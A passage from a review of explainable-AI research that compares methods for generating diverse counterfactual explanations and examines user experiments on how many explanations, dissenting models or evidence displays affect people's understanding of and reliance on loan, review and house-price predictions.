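Furman, Marszalek and colleagues (2025), in *DiCoFlex*, address both problems by training a generative model once and then using it for every applicant. The training examples pair each person with similar real people who received the other prediction. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) criticises many generative methods for needing correct counterfactuals to learn from, which do not exist in practice. *DiCoFlex* avoids this problem by learning from real neighbours instead.

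DiCoFlex took about 0.12 seconds to produce counterfactuals for 100 people, while DiCE took more than 1,000 seconds. On census data, DiCoFlex's counterfactuals were also closer to the original person, with an average distance of 0.58 on numerical features, compared with 5.10 for DiCE. On bank marketing data, however, DiCoFlex changed half of the categorical features, while DiCE changed 11 percent.

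DiCoFlex also scored higher than DiCE for diversity on all five datasets, but the comparison put DiCE at a disadvantage. Where possible, the researchers generated up to 100 counterfactuals with each method and picked ten valid ones at random. DiCE optimises a set as a whole, so ten random members of a large set are not the ten it would return if set to generate only ten.

*GradCFA* (2026), which combines counterfactuals with feature attribution, still uses the determinant as its diversity term. So does *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026), which adds rules that exclude impossible combinations of values. Its sets were about as diverse as those from DiCE on most datasets. The gap was largest where the rules allowed few alternatives, and some of DiCE's diversity there presumably comes from counterfactuals with impossible combinations of values.

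*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets and found that none was best overall. DiCE was among the methods that changed the fewest features, but its suggestions were only moderately realistic. The benchmark does not score diversity, so it cannot show which method produces the best set of explanations. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) proposes pooling the results of several good methods and discarding any counterfactual that another one beats on the chosen criteria. The procedure can then pick a single counterfactual from the rest. Diversity here helps the software find a good explanation, but the user may still see only one.

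### Explanations from different models

A scientist who asks why borrowers default needs explanations from more than one model. These can come from a Rashomon set, which contains the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. A simple way to sample this set is to train many models with different random starting points, settings or subsets of the data, discard those outside the margin, and explain the prediction with each remaining model.

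Such a sample contains only the models that the training procedure tends to find. If income ranks first in 70 of 100 sampled models, that number partly reflects how the analyst trained them and is not a 70 percent probability that income matters most.

Using different types of model can make a set of explanations more varied. White (2026), in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, trained six kinds of classifier on five datasets. The classifiers largely agreed in their predictions but relied on different features when no single feature dominated. White inferred which features each classifier relied on from a simpler model fitted to its predictions, so some of the differences may come from that fitting.

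### Training a model to disagree

Models that agree on the prediction cannot supply a dissenting explanation, which needs a second model with the opposite answer. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, show that accuracy limits how often this can happen. When two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong. Each disagreement therefore uses up an error, and

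share of cases where f and g disagree ≤ error rate of f + error rate of g

If two loan models are each wrong about 20 of 100 applications, they can disagree on at most 40, and only if they never make the same mistake. If each is wrong 5 percent of the time, they can disagree on at most 10 percent of cases. Two accurate models therefore give the same prediction in most cases.

Real models usually disagree less than the bound allows, because they get many of the same cases wrong. Reingold and colleagues trained two models to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with accuracies of 87 and 79 percent. With these accuracies, the models could disagree on at most 34 percent of the test reviews, but they disagreed on only 10 percent.

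To get more disagreement, they trained a second model in two ways. One adds a reward for predicting the opposite of the first model's answer, and the other gives extra weight to the training examples the first model got wrong. A setting λ controls the strength of each. The table shows the results against a first model that was about 88 percent accurate. The last column is calculated from their figures for the 320 test reviews.

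| Training of the second model | Its accuracy | Disagreement with the first | Disagreements where the second was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite answers, λ = 0 | 88.9% | 8.7% | 55% |
| Opposite answers, λ = 0.5 | 80.7% | 16.6% | 26% |
| Extra weight on errors, λ = 0 | 85.9% | 8.7% | 39% |
| Extra weight on errors, λ = 50 | 82.6% | 14.9% | 32% |

Both methods made the second model dissent much more often, but it was wrong in most of the added cases. With the first method, the share of disagreements in which the second model was right fell from just over half to about a quarter. A loan officer who gives the two sides equal weight would do worse with the model that dissents more often. The extra-weight method loses less accuracy, so it seems the better choice when a system needs more dissent.

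Reingold and colleagues also trained a model to disagree with the original prediction for one chosen review by adding that review to the training data with the opposite label. This flipped the prediction 54 percent of the time with all 1,280 training reviews and 91 percent of the time with only 320, because each example had more influence in the smaller set. Using the smaller set also reduced accuracy from 88 to 84 percent.

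For a neural network, they instead continued training on a single review until the model's prediction for it flipped. This worked within 20 steps for about 80 percent of reviews and barely affected accuracy. When the flip took fewer than five steps, however, the old and new explanations shared about 95 percent of their top features, so a user would see nearly the same words used to explain opposite predictions.

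An objection generated on request is also weaker evidence against a prediction than disagreement from an independently trained model, which gives the user some reason to doubt the prediction. If software can produce an objection to almost any prediction, the existence of an objection is not evidence that the prediction is wrong, and the user has to judge the argument on its merits.

### Separating diversity from noise

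Some differences between explanations come only from rerunning the software. Hwang and colleagues call this "explanation multiplicity" and define it by comparing two independent runs for the same case. It is present when

Pr[difference between the two explanations > τ] ≥ α

where τ is the smallest difference that counts and α is how often such a difference has to occur. Both are choices, and the experiments use only τ, reporting how often pairs of runs exceed it.

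To choose the threshold τ for rankings, Hwang and colleagues shuffle a common order of features by varying amounts and measure the average distance between the shuffled copies for each amount. They set τ to the smallest of these averages. For attribution scores, they divide a fixed total among the features at random and set τ to the typical distance between two such divisions.

In one study, researchers ran SHAP five times per case on four datasets, each time filling in missing features from a different sample of 100 records. The explanations looked stable when measured by the distance between their scores, with the share of pairs above the threshold rounding to 0 percent. The rankings looked much less stable. For one type of neural network, the top three features differed by more than the threshold in 24 to 49 percent of comparisons, depending on the dataset. On the worst dataset, Give Me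 Some Credit, two runs had different top features 42.9 percent of the time.

Both results can be true because features with close scores easily swap ranks. If one run gives income a score of −1.5 and debt −1.4, and the next gives them −1.4 and −1.5, the scores have hardly changed but the "main reason" for the refusal has. A notice that lists only the top reasons therefore makes small sampling errors look like large differences. Even high-confidence predictions did not always have stable rankings.

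Hwang and colleagues also varied how the model was trained while keeping the explanation settings fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than resampling on the smaller datasets and less on the larger ones. Each explanation may be true of its own model, so differences caused by retraining are not necessarily noise.

Before presenting two explanations as different, an analyst can rerun each method several times and check whether the methods differ from each other more than each differs from itself across runs. If they don't, the apparent diversity may be sampling error. This check can be slow, since one configuration for 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, and five runs take five times as long.

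Passing the check shows only that a difference is reproducible. Hwang and colleagues tried replacing the sample of records with a few cluster averages, which made SHAP far more consistent. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89 percent of the resulting top-three lists differed by more than the threshold from those computed with all the training records, compared with 6 percent for ordinary random samples. This happened because the cluster averages change what SHAP compares the applicant with.

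These numbers depend on the chosen thresholds, and exceeding a threshold doesn't mean that anyone was harmed. The experiments also did not fully control SHAP's random choice of feature combinations, so the different samples of records may not account for all the variation between runs.

### Do the scores match people's judgements?

Mothilal and colleagues scored diversity and also simulated a reader. They gave a simple program the original case and up to ten counterfactuals, and it classified each new case by the nearest of these. Its predictions matched the model's decisions on cases near the original about as well as LIME's did, although LIME used 5,000 samples. They describe the program as a best case for how a person might generalise from the examples. Real readers may skip examples or draw the wrong rule from them.

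*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven standard metrics, including the number and size of the changes, with people's ratings. Each of 167 participants rated 12 counterfactuals from a set of 85 about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. They rated whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers averaged these ratings into one score for the comparison.

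Six of the seven metrics had almost no correlation with the combined rating (between -0.1 and 0.1). The exception, at 0.31, measures how much closer the counterfactual is to real cases of its predicted class than to those of any other class. Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict the rating from all 127 possible combinations of the metrics, using several kinds of statistical model, but even the best kind did worse on average than guessing the mean rating.

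The correlations also varied by subject. Several metrics had moderate to strong negative correlations with ratings for mushrooms and positive ones for obesity, while heart disease showed no clear relationship. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and richer explanations for obesity. But 1 was the most favourable rating on their scale and 4 the least, and they do not mention reversing it. If they did not reverse it, the correlations imply the opposite preferences. The overall correlations are weak either way.

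With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per subject, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more, within each subject. All the counterfactuals came from a single method. One of the seven metrics is called "diversity", but it measures how unrelated the changed features are within one counterfactual. Participants rated counterfactuals one at a time rather than as sets, so the results do not show whether people would notice or value the differences that increase det(K).

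## Experiments on the number and diversity of counterfactuals

Three experiments have tested how people use sets of counterfactuals, and their results seem to conflict. In one, people learned less about a credit model from eight counterfactuals per applicant than from one. In another, people understood a loan refusal better with 23 counterfactuals than with one. In the third, people who saw two counterfactuals got more applicants accepted than people who saw a ranked list of reasons, but sometimes by much slower routes. Much of the conflict arises because the experiments gave people different tasks.

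### Learning how a model decides

Tompkins and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals teach people how a credit model works. They recruited 251 crowdworkers and analysed 208, after removing those whose written answers were nonsense. In the training phase, everyone saw the same eight loan applicants, each with 23 features, and the model's decision on each one. Each participant saw either zero, one, two, four or eight counterfactuals per applicant, and had to write down why each applicant had received that decision.

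Participants then saw eight new applicants, with the explanations no longer visible. They predicted the model's decision on each and ticked the features they thought mattered most for changing it. The feature score is calculated by averaging the model's weights for the ticked features for each applicant, then adding up the eight averages. It is highest for someone who ticks only the most influential feature each time.

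The sets of two, four and eight counterfactuals each had a low-diversity and a high-diversity version, which differed in how many of the changed features appeared in only one counterfactual.

| Counterfactuals per applicant | People | Feature score | Correct predictions (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 2.39 | 5.64 |
| 1 | 25 | 3.74 | 5.60 |
| 2, low diversity | 27 | 4.21 | 6.30 |
| 2, high diversity | 30 | 3.61 | 6.00 |
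| 4, low diversity | 22 | 2.81 | 5.64 |
| 4, high diversity | 21 | 3.36 | 5.62 |
| 8, low diversity | 20 | 2.34 | 5.55 |
| 8, high diversity | 24 | 2.37 | 5.46 |

The number of counterfactuals had a significant effect on the feature score but not on the predictions. With the two versions combined, the feature score was 3.89 for two counterfactuals, 3.08 for four and 2.35 for eight. People who saw one or two did better than people who saw none, but those who saw eight did not.

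Two counterfactuals did not differ significantly from one, although the paper's abstract favours two. The gap between 3.89 and 3.74 is about a tenth of a standard deviation. By a rough calculation, a comparison of groups of 57 and 25 people could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.9 points or more. The experiment therefore shows neither that two is better than one nor that they are equally good. The evidence that eight is too many is much stronger, because eight did significantly worse than one, two and four.

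Diversity made no significant difference to either task. On the feature score, the low-diversity group did better with two counterfactuals, the high-diversity group did better with four, and the groups scored almost the same with eight. But the difference in diversity between the versions was mild. A set counted as low in diversity if up to 67 percent of the changed features were unique to one counterfactual, and as high if more than 80 percent were. All the sets also came from Russell's method, which forbids changes it has already used, so no participant saw near-duplicates such as incomes of 50, 51 and 52. The experiment therefore did not test whether varied sets are better than repetitive ones.

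Trust did not change with the number or diversity of counterfactuals either. Participants answered four questions about their confidence in the model after a session averaging 33 minutes. Tompkins and colleagues acknowledge that trust might change with longer use, and that measuring reliance might give a different result.

### Understanding one refusal

Bove (2023), in *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, tested whether people understand a single loan refusal better when they see more ways to reverse it. Bove recruited 112 volunteers who knew little about AI or finance for the experiment, held in a Paris laboratory, and analysed data from 109. They read about Swann, a fictional freelance designer whom a bank's website has just refused a loan of 10,974 euros over 36 months.

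One group saw a single counterfactual. A second group saw 23 counterfactuals generated by DiCE, each on its own card and changing at most two features. A third group saw the same 23 cards with comparison aids that put the old and new values side by side, showed a feasibility rating for each change, and let people filter the cards by type of change or show only the most diverse ones.

Participants then judged statements such as that Swann would have qualified "if the loan term was 20 months instead of 36 months". They could agree, disagree or say they didn't know. To compare one counterfactual with 23, Bove used only seven questions, which people could answer from the one counterfactual all three groups saw. Bove used all 14 questions to compare the two groups that saw 23.

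| Average score | One counterfactual | 23 counterfactuals | 23 with comparison aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, 7 questions | 4.16 | 5.14 | 5.0 |
| Understanding, 14 questions | not compared | 9.78 | 9.66 |
| Satisfaction | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Both groups with 23 counterfactuals understood the refusal significantly better than the group with one, and the comparison aids did not improve understanding further. Without the aids, satisfaction rose from 2.1 to 2.5, which was not significant. Only the group with the aids was clearly more satisfied than the group with one. The abstract of the published version, *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, reports that several counterfactuals improve both understanding and satisfaction, but the results in the thesis support the claim about satisfaction only for people who also had the aids.

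A single counterfactual may have done badly because some participants didn't recognize it as an explanation. In written comments, eleven people who saw one card indicated that the interface had given no explanation, compared with two in each of the other groups. Seeing many cards in the same format may have made it clearer what a counterfactual is. If so, a one-sentence introduction might have narrowed the gap without the need to show 22 more cards.

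Bove also asked participants what Swann should do. Among people who saw one card, 21 added ideas of their own, such as finding a stable job, compared with 15 and 11 in the other two groups. The aids seem to have helped, since ten people who had them picked out the most feasible changes, compared with only four who had plain cards. This result matters more to an applicant than the questionnaire score, but it depends on one researcher's reading of short written answers.

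A longer list also led some people to think, mistakenly, that they could combine changes from different cards. Eight people with plain cards and seven with the aids thought this. One recommended a smaller loan, a new job and a wait of ten years, which came from three separate counterfactuals. Under the simple bank formula from the refused-loan example, someone who raised their income to 50 and cut their debt to 15 would get the loan, but only one of the two changes was needed. A more complicated model might reject the combination.

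The experiment had no group that saw between one and 23 counterfactuals, so it can't show that 23 is a good number. It also changed number and diversity together. Some of the counterfactuals were odd. One required an unrealistically large change in the loan amount, and some recommended more savings while others recommended less. Bove suggests that these may explain some of the dissatisfaction. Better counterfactuals might have changed the results for both one and 23.

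### Planning around facts the model doesn't know

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested whether people can act on what they read, which neither of these experiments did. They asked crowdworkers to act as career counsellors. In each task, the counsellor advised a student whom an employer had turned down for an internship. The student's résumé showed zero to five stars in each of four skills. A course added one star, and the counsellor could recommend up to four courses over the next three semesters.

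The timetable made this harder, because some courses ran only in certain semesters. The students were short of money and at risk of eviction, so they needed a plan that would work soon. The hiring model's inputs included the skills but not the timetable or the rent. Participants earned a bonus only if the student got the internship, and a larger one for a faster plan.

In Experiment 3, 102 participants did tasks with two types of explanation. One was a pair of counterfactuals, each giving star ratings that would have been enough to change the outcome. The other was a list of three skills in order of importance, without target ratings, similar to the reasons that credit scorers already give. The experiment therefore did not compare two counterfactuals with one.

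With two counterfactuals, 88.1 percent of applications succeeded, compared with 72.3 percent with the ranked list. The time to success depended on whether the suggested paths fitted the timetable.

| Which paths could be finished in two semesters | Average semesters, two counterfactuals | Average semesters, ranked list | Estimated share hired within two semesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.00 | 2.01 | 88% and 72% |
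| One | 2.13 | 2.34 | 77% and 48% |
| Neither | 2.95 | 2.36 | 4% and 46% |

The averages count only successful applications, which took either two or three semesters. An average of 2.95 means about 5 percent of the successes came in two semesters, and 2.36 means about 64 percent did. The last column multiplies these shares by the overall acceptance rates and lists the counterfactuals first. It is a rough estimate because acceptance may have varied with the timetable.

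When neither path fitted, a faster plan still existed, but people with counterfactuals rarely found it. Most followed one of the two paths, and some wrote that they had no choice. One explained that the student would risk eviction "no matter what". People with the ranked list more often skipped a skill that the college taught too late and put the courses into the next skill on the list.

Upadhyay and colleagues describe this as over-reliance. Participants mistakenly treated two workable plans as the only ones. This differs from over-reliance in the sense of following a wrong prediction, because both counterfactuals were correct and would have led to an offer. On Hirt and Markman's account, the second explanation should have prompted participants to imagine further possibilities. Perhaps people given exact targets are less inclined to look further, whereas people given a ranking have to make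 a plan themselves.

Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanation worked better in this task. They did not seem to notice the drawback of seeing two counterfactuals, and 75 percent preferred that format. In Experiment 2, 76 percent preferred a bar chart of each skill's importance to the ranked list, although the chart did not improve acceptance and led to slightly slower plans when the timetable was awkward.

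#### Were two counterfactuals better than one?

In Experiment 1, 100 participants achieved 78.5 percent acceptance with a single counterfactual and 77.2 percent with the ranked list, a difference that was not significant. When the counterfactual did not fit the timetable, success took 2.90 semesters, compared with 2.47 for the list. In Experiment 3, by contrast, two counterfactuals had a clear advantage over the list in acceptance.

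This makes it plausible that the second counterfactual raised acceptance, but the comparison is weak because the participants were different people and Experiment 3 included an extra kind of timetable. The ranked list also scored lower in Experiment 3, at 72.3 percent instead of 77.2, although its format had not changed, and this accounts for some of the larger gap.

The case for showing a second path is strongest when only one of the two fits. If people had seen one path, chosen at random, and always copied it, half would have finished in two semesters and half in three, for an average of 2.5. People who saw both paths averaged 2.13 semesters. This supports the argument that several suggestions help because nobody knows which one a person can follow. A second suggestion doesn't help in this way when neither fits.

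The data and the hiring model were artificial, and none of the participants faced eviction. A real applicant would have more reason to search for a faster route and would know more about their own life, but would also face more constraints that the model does not include.

### Why the results differ

| | Tompkins and colleagues | Bove | Upadhyay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learn a model, then judge new applicants | Answer questions about one refusal | Plan a new application |
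| Numbers compared | 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 per applicant | 1 and 23 | 2 and a ranked list |
| Explanations visible during the task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main result | 8 worse than 1, 2 or 4 | 23 better than 1 | More acceptances, but slow plans if neither path fitted |

The findings that eight counterfactuals are too many and that 23 are better than one are compatible. In the experiment by Tompkins and colleagues, participants in the eight-counterfactual group saw 64 counterfactuals over the eight training applicants, then had to extract a general rule and remember it. Bove's participants had 23 cards about one person and could look at them while answering. A long list does little harm if people can search it for the answer to a specific question.

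The tasks also require different knowledge. Knowing which few features matter most helps people learn a model, and additional counterfactuals may distract from those features. People planning a new application need only one suitable option, so more options help if one of them fits. Tompkins and colleagues also make this distinction, concluding that diverse counterfactuals did not improve understanding but that diversity could still be important when some options are infeasible.

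None of the three experiments tests the claim that several explanations lead to better-placed trust. Tompkins and colleagues asked about trust, but no participant had to decide whether to accept a prediction that might be wrong.

### Is cognitive load the reason eight did worse?

Tompkins and colleagues suggest that eight counterfactuals may have overloaded people. Of the participants who saw eight, 61 percent wanted fewer, compared with 25 to 30 percent of those who saw one, two or four. But the researchers did not measure mental effort, and other results fit the idea less well. The groups that saw eight predicted the model's decisions about as accurately as the other groups, and the number of "not sure" answers did not differ significantly between groups.

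The feature score is another possible explanation. Suppose a model uses four features with weights of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Someone who ticks only the first scores 0.8, and someone who ticks all four scores 0.4, although the second person may know just as much about the model. Russell's method should also use weaker features once it has used the strong ones. Someone who reads all eight counterfactuals carefully might therefore tick more features, including weaker ones, and score lower without being overloaded.

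If this were the whole explanation, high-diversity sets should have produced lower scores than low-diversity ones. They did with two counterfactuals but not with four. Knowing how many features each group ticked would help to test this explanation.

Bove's results also count against a simple version of the load explanation. Nine people complained about complexity when shown one counterfactual, and 17 did when shown 23, yet understanding improved with the longer list. The aids, which should have made the list easier to handle, did not reduce the number of complaints or raise the understanding score.

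A newer study, *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026), did measure effort. It let some participants adjust how the software generated counterfactuals, but kept the information available to each group equal. Participants who had control reported the most mental demand and frustration, but their understanding did not differ from that of the other groups. With 64 people in three groups, the study could have missed a moderate loss of understanding. It also varied control rather than the number of counterfactuals, so it shows only that more effort need not greatly reduce understanding.

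#### More information in one explanation

If the amount of information were the problem, a single explanation covering many counterfactuals should also confuse people. In an experiment with 252 crowdworkers, *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared counterfactuals that give exact values with ones that give ranges. An exact counterfactual might list an applicant income of $854, while the range version lists $412 to $1,013. The model approves any application that stays within all the stated ranges.

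People who saw ranges answered 9.24 of 12 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.46 for people who saw exact values, and they took no longer to answer. They were also more satisfied and reported slightly more trust. So people can take in much more information in about the same time when it is presented compactly.

However, the comparison favoured ranges, because some questions required participants to say whether the model would approve a new application, which a range can show directly. An exact counterfactual covers only one application, and 45 of the 125 people who saw exact values said they judged other applications by how close they seemed to that one, which is unreliable. The large gap shows that ranges contain useful information, but it doesn't show how many separate suggestions a person can handle.

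*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found a similar pattern in an online experiment. Compared with no explanation, ranges significantly improved both people's understanding of the model and what the study calls "demonstrated trust", while exact counterfactuals did not significantly improve either. Participants had to estimate the AI's prediction for new cases without an explanation in view, much as in the experiment by Tompkins and colleagues, where counterfactuals also did not significantly improve predictions.

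A range could replace several similar suggestions in a list. In the refused-loan example, "an income of at least 50, as long as your debt does not rise above 20" covers incomes of 50, 51 and 52 and many other cases. Paying off debt on the present income would still need its own suggestion.

Repetition across cases may even help people learn how a model behaves. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) tested explanations that apply the same pattern to a group of similar cases, and found "modest but definite improvements" in understanding among 207 people. A person who sees the same change reverse several decisions has reason to think that it matters in general. A method that deliberately varies its suggestions makes such patterns harder to spot.

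In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024) varied the number of features within one explanation, not the number of explanations. The 280 participants found explanations with two features the most understandable, which the researchers call a "sweet spot", but ratings of counterfactuals hardly depended on the number of features. The result gives no support for showing two counterfactuals.

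### How many to show

The best number of counterfactuals depends on what the person needs to do. One or two per case is a sensible choice for someone learning how a model works from a series of cases, because no result shows that more are better, and eight did worse. The case for giving several is stronger for someone who wants to reverse a decision, although the right number is less certain.

*Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) generated sets of 1 to 30 options for simulated users who differed in which changes they found difficult. As few as three options satisfied a large share of them, which suggests that extra options quickly become less useful. But simulated users evaluate every option perfectly, so a longer list can never harm them. The researchers stopped at 30 because real people would struggle to compare so many.

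Loan applicants seem to want a choice of suggestions. *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse* (2023) asked 40 students and employees what they would expect from a bank that refused them a loan. The options included a single list of suggestions and a set of alternative lists, and only 10 percent preferred a single list or a form of help outside the main options. The survey asked only one question, about an imaginary refusal, and the experiments by Upadhyay and colleagues are a reason to treat stated preferences with caution.

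Instead of giving applicants a long list, a system can ask about their circumstances. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues, 2024) compared an interface that asks about preferences and guides people to a solution with one that lets them explore and change alternative plans. People found the guided version more efficient but felt less free to try out what-if scenarios. The exploratory version tended to seem inefficient because of the time they spent exploring. The researchers suggest combining the two by letting people explore while gently guiding them towards a workable plan.

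*GAM Coach* (2023), a tool that combines these approaches, lets people state which changes they can make and then choose among several plans. Upadhyay and colleagues report that participants in a study of 41 crowdworkers found it useful and preferred personalised plans to the default ones. They recommend testing such tools on tasks with constraints that the model does not account for, where people's satisfaction may not reflect their success.

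*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review, still recommends making counterfactuals diverse enough to give users different options. The null result on diversity from Tompkins and colleagues does not refute this advice, because nobody in their experiment had to carry out a change. The closest support is the case where only one of two paths fitted the timetable, but the comparison there was with a ranked list.

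Two or three clearly different options therefore seem a reasonable default for a refused applicant. The bank should also say that other combinations of changes may work, since people given two counterfactuals often didn't look for others. It could add a ranked list of reasons to help people find those combinations. Upadhyay and colleagues tested the list and the counterfactuals only separately, so it is not known whether people would use them well together.

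Lenders may also want to keep the list short because an applicant with enough counterfactuals can reconstruct the decision rule and look for ways to game it. Upadhyay and colleagues limited their sets to two for this reason. In the refused-loan example, two are already enough. An income of 50 with a debt of 20 and an income of 40 with a debt of 15 both lie exactly on the approval line, and anyone who knows that the line is straight can draw it through those two points. Reconstructing a rule that uses a weighted sum of 20 features would generally take 20 such points.

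## Experiments that show the case for competing answers

Other researchers have shown people reasons for more than one answer and asked them to accept or reject the AI's prediction. People then usually follow fewer of the AI's wrong answers, but often fewer of its right ones too, so the overall effect on their decisions depends on how often the AI is wrong.

### A second model that disagrees

Reingold and colleagues tested dissenting explanations on the task for which they had trained disagreeing models, telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They recruited 178 people online, and each judged the same 20 reviews. Everyone saw the more accurate model's prediction for each review, which was wrong for 8 of them. The four groups differed in what came with the prediction:

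- nothing else
- the review with the words that supported the prediction highlighted
- the same highlighted words, followed by a second model's opposite prediction and the words that supported it
- the first model's evidence on both sides, with words suggesting a genuine review in one colour and words suggesting a fake in another

People who saw the dissenting explanation agreed with significantly fewer of the eight wrong predictions than people who saw one supporting explanation. They also agreed with fewer of them than people who saw one model's evidence for and against the prediction, so the effect doesn't come simply from having more to read or seeing contrary evidence. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Trust, rated from 1 to 5, was lowest in the group that saw dissenting explanations.

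A single explanation did not increase overreliance compared with the prediction alone. Reingold and colleagues had expected an increase, as psychological research on explaining a claim would suggest.

However, if overreliance falls and accuracy stays the same, people must also be rejecting more correct predictions. On a yes-or-no question, someone who rejects one more wrong prediction gets one more review right, so their total stays the same only if they also reject one more correct prediction. Reingold and colleagues correctly argue that accuracy would have fallen if dissent had only made people reject more correct predictions, but it would stay the same if dissent made them reject equally many additional correct and wrong predictions.

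A later comparison supports this reading. Reingold and colleagues gave the same reviews to 45 people without any AI, who got 61 percent right, about as many as the groups with AI. The dissent group's answers differed significantly from the unaided group's on only one of the 20 reviews. People who saw one explanation agreed with the model much more than unaided people did, scoring 0.34 compared with 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

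The dissent therefore seems to have cancelled the AI's influence and left people to rely on their own judgement. One participant described glancing at the AI's highlighted words and then deciding independently. The second explanation had the same effect in Hirt and Markman's firefighter experiment.

Cancelling the AI's influence did not make people less accurate here because of how the researchers chose the reviews. They drew the reviews from the 10 percent of the test set on which the two models disagreed, and picked a mix on which the first model was right only about 60 percent of the time. Unaided people were also right about 60 percent of the time on these reviews. On the full test set the model was right 87 percent of the time, and people who ignored it there would do much worse. A real system could show a dissenting explanation only where its models disagreed, so people could still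 follow the AI on the other 90 percent.

The experiment also had no group that saw the second model's opposite prediction without its explanation. Seeing that prediction alone might have had the same effect.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a similar result for panels of three AI advisers. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to follow the majority but did not necessarily make people's decisions more accurate.

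### Conflicting answers from a chatbot

*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence on whether disagreement makes people selective. It studied several answers to a question, each with supporting details, rather than several explanations of a prediction. The 252 participants first guessed which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. They then read one, two or three chatbot passages, some of which correctly named the United Kingdom while others named Germany.

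The table counts people whose first guess differed from the chatbot's answer, and shows how many switched to it. When three passages conflicted, the chatbot's answer is the one that two of them gave. The totals are sums of the subgroups that Lee and colleagues report.

| Passages | Switched when the chatbot's answer was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
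| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Disagreement made people less willing to switch answers, by about the same amount whether switching would have corrected a wrong answer or made a right answer wrong. These are small numbers from a single factual question, but they fit the results of the hotel review experiment, where disagreement also made people rely on the AI less without making them noticeably better at judging when to rely on it.

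People also rated the chatbot as less capable when its passages conflicted. Average comprehension, measured by three questions about the passages, was about the same whether the passages agreed or not. Conflict showed a benefit for comprehension only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many of the passages were right and whether a wrong one came first. The adjusted gain was 0.13 standard deviations, and it was significant for people who read two passages but not for those who read three.

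Some people given three passages took a majority vote. One was confident in the wrong answer because Germany "came out twice". Lee and colleagues suggest that a third passage also added too much reading, although they did not measure mental effort.

### Evidence for every option

A dissenting explanation still comes with a recommendation, whereas Miller's evaluative AI offers only evidence. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a version for judging whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price.

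Their system measures how far each feature of the house supports each price range, using a quantity called the weight of evidence:

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Here h is a hypothesis, such as "the price is low", and x is a feature, such as "the house is over 50 years old". The weight is positive if the feature is more common when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and negative if it is less common.

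Suppose there are equally many houses in each price range, and 60 percent of the low-priced ones, 30 percent of the medium ones and 10 percent of the high ones are over 50 years old. Using natural logarithms, the weights for an old house are:

- low price: log(0.60/0.20) = 1.10
- medium price: log(0.30/0.35) = −0.15
- high price: log(0.10/0.45) = −1.50

The second number in each bracket is the average for the other two price ranges. The house's age is strong evidence for a low price, strong evidence against a high one and nearly neutral about a medium one. A weight of 1.10 means the feature triples the odds. Knowing the age therefore raises the odds of a low price from 1 to 2 (a 33 percent chance) to 3 to 2 (60 percent). The system weighs each of six features this way, treating them as independent, and people can add up the weights for each price range.

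Le and colleagues had 302 people judge 12 houses. One group saw the AI's predicted price range and the weights for it. A second group saw the same weights without the prediction or a label identifying the price range. The third group saw labelled weights for all three price ranges but no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

Participants divided 100 points among the three prices to show how likely they thought each was. The researchers scored them with a version of the Brier score, which measures the gap between a person's confidence and what turned out to be true:

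Brier score = average of (C − A)²

C is the person's confidence in their answer, from 0 to 1, and A is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 80 percent confidence scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Unlabelled evidence | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
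| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Underreliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

For the two groups that saw no prediction, reliance means agreeing with the prediction the AI would have shown. People with evidence for all three prices had significantly better Brier scores than either of the other groups, without taking longer. They were much less likely than the group with a prediction to be wrong when the AI was wrong, but somewhat more likely to disagree with it when it was right.

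Hiding the prediction accounts for the fall in overreliance, which was about 20 points in both groups that saw no prediction. Evidence on all three prices limited the resulting underreliance to 24 percent, compared with 41 percent in the other group. Some of that difference may come from the labels, because people with unlabelled evidence had to guess which price it supported, and many ignored it.

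#### Did people get more answers right?

The Brier score can improve without more right answers, because this version also rewards doubt. Lower scores are better, yet someone who puts 40 points on their chosen price scores 0.36 if it is right and 0.16 if it is wrong.

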